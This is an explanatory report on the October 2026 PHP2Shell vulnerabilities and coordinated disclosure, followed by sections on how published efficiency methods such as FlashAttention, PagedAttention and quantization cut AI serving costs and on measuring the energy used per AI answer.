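The largest recent case involves PHP, a programming language that many websites run on their servers. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a server without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes figures from Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. According to Prince, Cloudflare saw thousands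 of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

Meanwhile, installation was slow. Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026) cites data from the internet-scanning company Censys showing that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November, 29 days later. The true number is uncertain. The internet company Akamai mentions estimates of two to more than five million exposed machines, and outside scans often misjudge whether a server has the patch. Still, slow installation is unsurprising, since Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported.

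In the model, such an early exploit and such a slow rollout produce a very large exposure, but the recorded damage was much smaller. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts concluded that people had overestimated the danger.

An exploit for one PHP server rarely works on the next because memory is laid out differently depending on the version, the add-ons and the application, as the security company Hacktron explains in *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Hacktron found that the most advanced AI models could adapt an exploit to a new target in hours, while the open-weight models it tested could not. If open-weight models gain this ability, unpatched servers will become easier to attack.

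Hacktron reports that one campaign took control of 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, though owners may not have thought of the devices as PHP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers also used the flaws against Check Point's security gateways from 30 October, nine days after the patch.

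Attackers have historically exploited only about 5 to 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities, says Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, in UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP*. He sees no sign of an increase, but he thinks the time from a first demonstration to its use in attackers' toolkits has fallen from one or two months to hours or days. Operators therefore have to react quickly to a small number of patches, often without knowing in advance which ones.

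### Whether maintainers should hide fixes

Open-source maintainers can't easily hide a security fix from attackers, because every change to the code is public. They can avoid mentioning security or hold back the description, but attackers can still read the change itself. In the Firefox study, the repairs had been in the public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Mozilla had kept its detailed fault reports private, but the models didn't need them.

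Small public clues can also reveal secrets. Before PHP's maintainers named the repaired versions, researcher Kevin Beaumont worked out their likely numbers from early builds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's broader argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, which makes secrecy less useful for open-source projects.

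Hiding a fix might still slow some attackers. Xiao and colleagues gave the models patches that the researchers already knew were security fixes. An attacker looking for an unannounced fix would first have to find it among hundreds of ordinary changes, and the study did not test how well models can do that.

Silent fixes have disadvantages for users, however. Many operators postpone routine updates but install security patches quickly, so an operator who doesn't know that an update closes a serious hole has little reason to hurry. Companies that maintain older versions of a program can't copy a fix they haven't noticed. Operators who can't update need to know which settings reduce the danger. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists several such settings for each flaw and warns that none of them makes a server safe. The project couldn't have given that advice without revealing the flaws.

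A short delay in publishing the details is easier to defend. The day before its October release, PHP's team announced the release time and the severity of the flaws without describing them. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised readers to use the wait to list every machine that ran PHP and find out who was responsible for updating it. In the model, such preparation speeds up installation once the patch is out, while the announcement gives an attacker very little to work from. PHP's team announced its November release in the same way.

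More frequent releases also help. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are added to the code at random times, they wait on average half the interval between releases, so this change would cut the average wait from about 15 days to three or four. Firefox also downloads updates automatically, so the user only has to restart the browser.

Some systems can't keep up with that pace. Medical devices and industrial machinery may have fixed maintenance dates, or depend on their manufacturer for every change. Xiao and colleagues argue that a more lasting answer is to reduce the number of faults, for example by rewriting important components in languages that prevent common memory errors. Operators can also take a system offline until they have patched it. London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia did this during the PHP emergency, and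 Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Defenders have more time to prepare if they learn of a vulnerability before a patch is public. In coordinated disclosure, the maintainers write the patch while the vulnerability is still private. If many companies ship the program in their own products, the maintainers may send these distributors the patch early under an *embargo*, an agreed period of secrecy. On an agreed date, everyone releases their patched versions and the maintainers publish the details of the vulnerability.

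The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes a private report as a head start and lets the maintainer set the timetable. People who find vulnerabilities often set their own deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities, made 90 days a common standard, after which the finder publishes even if there is no patch. The deadline protects users when a maintainer would otherwise never fix the vulnerability.

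PHP's history suggests why such pressure can be useful. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a developer working for the project noticed signs of one of the two flaws in 2024. Nobody had shown how an attacker could use it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party add-ons. The maintainers could not agree on a repair, and work stalled. The flaw became their top priority on 11 August 2026, when the security company Calif and OpenAI each demonstrated or described the danger. The project has since called the delay an organisational failure.

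AI companies that search for flaws have adopted the same general practice. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced rules for reporting flaws in other people's software and said coordination would become more necessary as AI systems improved. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that AI agents find as well as those staff come across while using a program.

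During an embargo, participants often mark information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share it. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* dates the protocol to 1999 and notes that it is not legally binding, so it works only as long as people choose to respect it.

Anand argues that AI has weakened the arrangement, because the 90-day custom assumes that probably no one else has found the flaw, or at least that others will take a while to find it. When he reported a flaw in an online shop in April, the company told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. If ten people had already reported it, someone who wanted to exploit it might have found it too.

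An embargo can fail even if every participant keeps to it. In the spring of 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of vulnerability published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

### The leaks before the PHP release

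The PHP embargo lasted longer and failed in several ways at once. The maintainers planned to release the patches on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of the last day, and the table adds Amazon's observations, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server, set up to attract attackers, records an attempt to use the flaws |
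| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to spread on forums and social media, with some false details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's team publishes an advance notice and moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys start to record a series of further attempts |
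| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a distributor of ready-made software packages, publishes packages containing the repair |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's team releases the patches |

At least one of the leaks was an honest mistake, which can happen when a warning passes from person to person and its embargo isn't passed on with it. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant posted the CVE numbers to alert other administrators. He said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same.

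Chainguard's early release is more controversial. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now analyse the fix while most users had no way to install it. This lasted more than six hours. Chainguard's head, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had decided after talking to several other researchers. He said the company had made the fix available to everyone, not only its customers, and had told the group immediately.

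Amazon's records show that some attackers already had information by then, though Amazon could not tell whether their attempts would have worked on real servers. This supports Lorenc's view that waiting had a downside. But most servers get PHP from other distributors, and their operators could not simply switch to Chainguard's packages that morning. The early release gave those operators no protection and shortened the attackers' work.

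Filters can also reveal a flaw. Companies that sit between a website and its visitors can block malicious requests before the site's owner has patched anything. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticises a competitor for switching on such a filter for PHP before the agreed time, because anyone could send test requests and learn about the flaw from which ones were blocked. Fastly sells the same kind of protection, so it has a commercial reason to criticise, but the technical point is sound. But waiting would have left the competitor's customers unprotected while attacks were already under way.

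The embargo still achieved a good deal. It kept the flaws out of public view for about ten weeks while the maintainers rebuilt part of PHP's engine, and it gave distributors time to prepare packages. On the day of the release, users of supported versions could install a fix, unlike Linux users facing Dirty Frag.

### OpenAI's proposal for deciding who hears first

OpenAI, whose models had helped find the PHP flaws, drew on this experience for a general plan. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes its five stages, which are meant for critical flaws in software that many products share:

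1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a repair. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways round it and for similar faults.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get early access. A distributor might adapt the repair to an older version, for instance, and a security company might write a filter.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
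4. Once the repair and the release plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and continues to help operators install the patch.

OpenAI proposes three criteria for early access: how much an organisation can do to protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Similar organisations should get similar treatment. The information each one receives would depend on its task, and could range from signs of an attack to look for in network records to a working demonstration of the flaw. The maintainers would make the final decision. They would reconsider the release date if attackers began using the flaw, if a leak or public code change exposed it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

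Each additional organisation told before release increases both the protection on release day and the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak among k organisations is then 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 39 per cent for 50 organisations and 87 per cent for 200. A shorter embargo probably lowers each one's risk, so it makes sense to tell the largest group last, as OpenAI suggests.

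People could disagree about who meets the criteria. A large hosting company would qualify easily because it can protect thousands of customers and afford a secure team. A hospital that runs its own server would probably learn of the fix on release day. Telling large companies first may be the right way to reduce total exposure, but it gives them an advantage they can sell. PHP's maintainers would also have to judge who qualifies, and the PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

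Some companies are building early-access groups. Members of Chainguard's Athena coalition pool vulnerabilities that AI models have found, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that members receive repaired versions before public disclosure. Athena bases early access on membership, whereas OpenAI would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. The coalition says it also coordinates disclosure to the original projects, but everyone outside it stays unprotected in the meantime.

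OpenAI has asked for outside views on how long embargoes should last and how to repair older versions that no longer get security updates. It also asks whether governments or operators that have lost administrative access to a system they own or manage should be allowed to patch it by getting in through a vulnerability. This could fix devices that would otherwise stay unpatched for years, but it would mean deliberately running an exploit, and the repair could break a machine that nobody is monitoring.

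### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has set up its own system for handling reports, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it with the defence department. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), companies take part voluntarily and have no duty to report anything. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

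The working system does less than the White House announced when it promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the software takes in reports, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the valid ones to VINCE, the platform that CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure with the companies concerned. Removing duplicates would relieve maintainers who receive the same AI-generated finding many times, but someone still has to write each fix.

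Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect its collection of unrepaired vulnerabilities from attackers. The main legal protections for companies that share such information with the government were also due to expire on 30 September 2026, less than three months after the launch, so a company deciding whether to report a flaw could not be sure the protections would last until the flaw was repaired.

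## How published efficiency methods lower the cost of AI

Developers can publish an efficiency method as soon as it works, without an embargo, because people who adopt it late only pay more for a while. They aren't left open to attack, as people who install a security patch late are. The savings depend on which part of the cost of producing an answer the method reduces.

### Where the cost of an answer arises

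A language model writes an answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from its main memory and perform about two arithmetic operations per weight. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model with 13 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 26 gigabytes. The chip's memory delivers about 1.5 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights takes about 17 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's top speed. A chip that serves one user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

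Servers reduce this waste by handling several requests together, because the chip can fetch the weights once and use them for a token in every request. But each request also needs memory of its own. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. In a 13-billion-weight model called OPT, this *KV cache* needs:

2 sets × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 800 kilobytes per token

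A request of 2,048 tokens, the longest OPT can handle, needs about 1.6 gigabytes of memory. The number of requests that fit in memory at once therefore limits how well the server can use its chip.

Idle chips are expensive because most of their cost comes before they do any work. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything in it lasted five years, the upfront cost would be about nine-tenths of the total over that period.

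The cost of an answer then follows from the price of the chip and how fast it produces tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

For example, if a chip costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.83. At 2,500 tokens a second, they cost $0.33.

### Attention in fast memory

FlashAttention saves time by keeping blocks of the attention calculation in the chip's fast memory, which on an A100 delivers data about ten times as quickly as the main memory. Dao and colleagues show that, for a text of N tokens, standard attention moves an amount of data proportional to Nd + N², while FlashAttention moves an amount proportional to N²d²/M. Here d is the number of values that represent a token in one part of the calculation, and M is how many numbers fit in fast memory. If d is 64 and M is 50,000, the N² term shrinks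 to about one-twelfth of its size. The actual saving also depends on constants that these expressions leave out. In practice, they measured up to nine times fewer memory accesses. They also proved that no exact method can improve on this rate of growth for every size of fast memory.

Speeding up the attention step speeds up the whole model by less, because the model does other work too. Training GPT-2 with FlashAttention was about three times as fast as with two widely used programs. For BERT, an older language model, FlashAttention beat the previous training record by 15 per cent. The program that set that record was carefully tuned, and the texts were only 512 tokens long, so attention made up less of the work.

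FlashAttention remains important in current systems. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes the FlashAttention family as competitive in speed with methods that only approximate the result. It also reports that FlashAttention saves more in models that store fewer keys and values, because there is less data to move.

### More users on the same chip

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38 per cent of the memory that serving programs set aside for KV caches held useful data. The programs stored each cache in one continuous stretch of memory and, because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, reserved enough space for the longest possible answer.

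PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory. The server gives a request another block only when the request needs one, and tracks where each block is. Operating systems have long managed computer memory in a similar way. Requests can also share blocks. For example, if a user asks for several answers to one question, the server can store the question's cache once.

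Kwon and colleagues built vLLM around this method and released the code. At the same response times, vLLM served two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems they tested, without changing the model's answers.

Storing the cache in scattered blocks also means that programmers have to rewrite the attention program to find them. In *vAttention*, Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) measured vLLM's paged attention program as up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, which used continuous memory. FlashAttention-3 did not support paged memory when it came out. vAttention makes the cache look continuous to the attention program while still assigning physical memory only as needed. Its developers could identify and address these problems because paged attention and FlashAttention were both public.

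### Weights with fewer bits

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Suppose a small group of weights is 0.12, −0.33 and 0.70. A program can divide them by a shared scale of 0.1, round the results and store 1, −3 and 7. When the model runs, the program multiplies these by 0.1 to get 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7. The weights are slightly wrong but take up about a quarter of the space, so the chip can fetch them about four times as fast.

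These rounding errors can make the answers worse, so researchers look for ways to choose stored values that limit the damage. GPTQ, a method published in 2022, reduced models with up to 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy, and its developers measured text generation about 3.25 times as fast on an A100 GPU. Chip makers have also added direct support for shorter numbers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that this support has raised computing power per dollar by up to ten times.

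The table shows the effect of these methods on the 13-billion-weight model running on a 40-gigabyte chip. The calculation assumes the chip costs $3 an hour, each request has 500 tokens in its cache, and 12 gigabytes are available for caches when the weights use 16 bits. The speeds are upper limits because the calculation counts only the time it takes to read the weights and caches from memory.

| Arrangement | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
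|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 1 | 57 | $14.67 |
| Memory reserved for the longest possible request | 7 | 365 | $2.29 |
| Memory assigned in blocks | 30 | 1,184 | $0.70 |
| Memory assigned in blocks, with 4-bit weights | 78 | 3,103 | $0.27 |

Assigning memory in blocks makes the server about 3.2 times as fast in this example, within the two-to-four-times range that Kwon and colleagues measured. Quantization gives the chip fewer bytes to read and frees memory for more requests. Most of the gain disappears if there are only a few users, because most of the server's 78 places stay empty.

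Future savings from quantization may be smaller, because weights stored in 4 bits have few bits left to remove. In 2024 the investment firm a16z called further progress from quantization less certain than progress from other methods.

### DeepSeek's methods and prices

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published its models' weights and detailed accounts of how it reduced the models' cost. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, stores keys and values in compressed form. DeepSeek reported that this made the KV cache, which holds them, 93 per cent smaller than in its previous large model. V3, released that December, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token to a few specialised groups of weights. The server still has to keep all 671 billion in memory, so the design suits operators with many chips and many users.

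Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models offered many of the best combinations of price and test score at moderate and high prices. Ordinary models were better value at the lowest prices. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

In February 2025 DeepSeek released several of its internal programs over a week. They included an attention program for the compressed cache, a library for calculations with 8-bit numbers, and software that moves tokens between chips holding different experts. The developers of vLLM and its rival SGLang built support for DeepSeek's designs into their servers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, used the same compressed attention in its Kimi K2 model.

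DeepSeek's report on V3 also gave a training cost of $5.576 million, a figure people often misunderstand. The company counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rent of $2 an hour. According to the report, the total covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on buying chips.

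DeepSeek's prices were already low before V3. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a newsletter article from 2024, lists V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, 46 per cent less than a few months earlier. GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60 for the same amounts. In February 2025 DeepSeek raised V3's price by ending an introductory discount. In September it cut prices by more than half when it released an experimental model with a form of attention that needs less computation. The company's prices therefore depend on commercial decisions as well as technical progress.

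In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) attributes 34 per cent of a sharp fall in quality-adjusted AI prices in February 2025 to the arrival of DeepSeek's R1 model, and 13 per cent to OpenAI's o3-mini. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite*, an article from the autumn of 2026, links falling token prices to freely available Chinese models and deliberate price cuts. It cites an index of token prices that stood at $0.97 per million tokens on 1 September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026.

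### How fast prices are falling

Everyone who has measured the price of AI over several years finds that it has fallen, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached fixed scores on six tests, and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

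Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. For models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that took into account the number of tokens used. They found that costs fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes their most striking example, a science test on which OpenAI's o3 achieved a certain score in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

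Other estimates of how fast prices fall are much lower. Zhu adjusted listed token prices across the market for capability and found that they fell by about 40 per cent a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, found that the price of cheap models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years.

| Estimate | Price measured | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 2023 to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
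| Emberson and Roodman | One test question, from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 2023 to 2026 | About 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test, for models with the best price for their score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Tokens from cheap and mid-priced models | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold |

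The estimates disagree partly because they track different models. The higher ones follow whichever model is cheapest at the time, but most users don't switch every time a better offer appears. Zhu found that the listed prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 per cent a year, so nearly all the saving came from new models. A company that kept its product on the same model would have saved very little.

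A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves but an answer takes four times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but had to use token counts from the summer of 2026 for earlier months. Zhu could not tell from the data whether that price was rising or falling, and the revised paper withdraws an earlier result on it.

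Prices fall fastest for abilities that have only just appeared. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of reaching a given score fell by an average of 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reached it, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. At those rates, prices would fall about 75-fold and 5-fold over a full year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast on a science test, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average across scores can therefore depend heavily on which scores it includes.

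Finally, test scores are an imperfect measure of ability because developers may have trained models on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. When Zhu recalculated the index without six suspect tests, the central estimate of the yearly fall dropped from about 40 to 29 per cent, with a margin of error that included no fall. Removing the tests changed the measured distances between models but hardly affected their ranking. Zhu's index also showed no fall from January to July 2026, so a rate from 2024 or 2025 is a poor basis for predicting next year's prices.

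### How much of the fall comes from publication

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They reasoned that anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The trend for open-weight models should then mostly reflect better technology. They divided that trend by an estimate of hardware progress and treated what remained as better methods. The difference between open-weight models and the rest gave them a figure for competition. Their results for two tests are roughly:

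science questions: 3.2 (methods) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

mathematics problems: 3.3 (methods) × 1.43 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition) ≈ 11.7

Better methods therefore cut the price of answers of the same quality to about a third each year, but the margins of error are wide. When the analysis included all open-weight models rather than only those with the best prices, there was no clear gain from better methods on the science test.

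Even a precise estimate of how much better methods reduce the cost of AI would not show how much of the reduction came from published methods. Gundlach and colleagues count any improvement outside hardware, including better training data and techniques that companies keep secret. A laboratory may combine FlashAttention with ten private improvements and publish only the price of the result. Researchers outside the company can't tell which of these improvements produced the saving.

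Publication also caused some of the price decline that the calculation attributes to competition. As a16z points out, Meta, Mistral and others released open model weights, which allowed many companies to host the same model and reduced profit margins. Prices can also fall without any change in technology, because a developer accepts a loss or gives up a temporary premium on a new ability.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without publication. Dao and colleagues built FlashAttention from two well-established techniques, so a large laboratory might have combined them privately. But most of its users could not have written the program themselves. The best evidence for the value of publication comes from individual programs. Anyone who replaced an older serving system with vLLM in 2023 could get two to four times as much work from the same chip, and that gain didn't depend on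 prices or competition.

### Who gains from cheaper AI

Cheaper AI helps small research groups most when the work doesn't require the newest model. For example, the 1Password study of AI-written patches cost roughly $13,000 to $19,000, based on its reported prices per attempt. If the price of the same ability fell to a fifth, another group could repeat the study for about $2,600 to $3,900. Universities can also run open-weight models on their own chips, where a method such as PagedAttention directly increases the number of experiments they can run.

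But safety researchers often need to test the newest models, which are becoming more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as reaching older levels of performance became cheaper. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on a single programming test. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that such expenses strain startups and academic laboratories. Epoch AI explains that harder tasks often need more steps, and that a developer can't spread the cost of those steps over many users as it can with the cost of training.

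Small firms benefit when they can change suppliers. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and middle prices. A firm using one can move to another host without changing the model, or run it on its own machine. In 2025 Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A small clinic could use one without sending patient records to an outside company. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that rapid price falls make it harder for AI companies to keep customers and earn steady revenue.

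Lower prices could help poorer countries too, though *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, argues that countries also need infrastructure, institutions and skilled people to turn cheap AI into higher productivity. A hospital with an unreliable internet connection, for example, gains little if the price per token falls from $0.83 to $0.33. The article also warns that a lower cost of producing an answer doesn't guarantee a lower price for the user.

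Some critics object that large companies gain the most from published methods, and in absolute terms they almost certainly do. If a method cuts computing costs by 60 per cent, a company that spends $1 billion a year saves $600 million, while a university group that spends $10,000 saves $6,000. The company also has engineers who can adopt the method quickly, and it can spend the savings on training a larger model. Mixture-of-experts models add to this advantage because they work best with many chips and a steady flow of requests.

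Withholding the method would probably widen the gap. Suppose a secret method lets one company produce a million tokens for $0.33, while its rivals pay $0.83. The company can charge $0.80, win customers from its rivals and keep $0.47 per million tokens. Once the method is public, rivals can also cut their costs to $0.33, and competition can push the price down towards that level. The company loses most of its extra profit, and the saving goes to users, including any who want to misuse the model.

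This argument works only if rivals have suitable chips and can adopt the method. If two or three companies owned nearly all the hardware, they could keep prices high even if the methods were public. Publication also can't make up for the growing amount of computing the newest models use. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of running these models keeps rising, only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to afford them.

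## Whether lower energy per task lowers total energy use

Methods that make AI answers cheaper usually also save electricity, because a chip that finishes an answer sooner draws power for less time. But AI's total electricity use falls only if people don't respond by asking for many more answers or much longer ones.

### Measuring the energy of an answer

AI chips use only part of the electricity behind an answer. The server around them has ordinary processors and memory, the operator keeps spare machines running in case traffic rises, and cooling and power conversion take a further share. The full figure is:

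energy per answer = (AI chips + processors and memory + idle machines + cooling and other overhead) ÷ number of answers

Many published energy figures count only the electricity used by the chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared chip readings with the power draw of a whole server and found that they missed 41 to 45 per cent of the server's electricity use.

The energy used per token also depends on how many requests a server handles together. When Luo and colleagues sent their server one request a second, it drew 1,185 watts and produced 401 tokens a second. At 16 requests a second, it drew 1,375 watts and produced 1,494 tokens a second. Output rose almost fourfold for 16 per cent more power, so each token took 0.92 joules instead of 2.96. (Energy per AI answer is usually given in watt-hours, each equal to 3,600 joules.) The AI Energy Score, a public rating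 of models, tests them with one request at a time. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) warns that this inflates the figures, because real services keep their chips busier.

Such choices can change the measured energy per answer severalfold for the same model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two published measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. One implied about 0.28 watt-hours per answer and the other about 1.7.

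### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the energy use of the company's AI assistant, Gemini, in normal service. They recorded the power that servers drew in its data centres, added idle machines and overhead, and divided by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips used 0.14 of this, processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. The figure excludes training, external networks and the user's device. The team got 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

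The team also reports that the median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in a year. It attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. A 33-fold drop implies that a median prompt took about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, which is high compared with an outside researcher's 2023 estimate of about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT prompt.

To calculate the median, Google works out the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranks the models by that average, and takes the average of the model that serves the middle prompt. If Google moves most prompts to a smaller model, the median drops at once, even if no model has become more efficient. The 33-fold fall therefore doesn't measure how much less energy the same answer takes.

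A median also can't give Google's total energy use, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. Suppose 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 24. The median is still 0.24, but the mean is 0.48, twice as high. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would pull the mean well above what a typical prompt uses. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know about an ordinary question, but someone planning a power station needs the mean.

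*Where Do the Joules Go?* calls Google's figure the most comprehensive one published but objects that the measurements come from internal systems, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurements. Google's separate claim of a 44-fold fall in carbon emissions is open to objection too, because it credits the company for clean electricity it buys. The grids that supplied its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024, but Google used a figure of 94 after counting its purchases. Without that credit, the electricity for a median prompt would account for about 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide instead of 0.02.

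Even so, Google has explained far more than OpenAI. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours but did not say what that figure covered.

### Long answers and agents

Short text prompts are a poor guide to the energy use of newer AI applications. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that a typical query to a very large model uses 0.31 watt-hours, and that a query with an answer 15 times as long uses 3.91 watt-hours. Luo and colleagues measured two harder kinds of work, competition mathematics problems and programming tasks in which a model acted as an agent, reading files and running tests until it had finished.

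| Task | Watt-hours | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Data centre in normal service |
| Typical query to a very large model | 0.31 | Estimate for busy servers, with overhead |
| Query with an answer 15 times as long | 3.91 | Same kind of estimate |
| Competition mathematics problem, with reasoning | 87 | Whole server, one request at a time |
| Programming task by an agent | 830 | Whole server, one request at a time |

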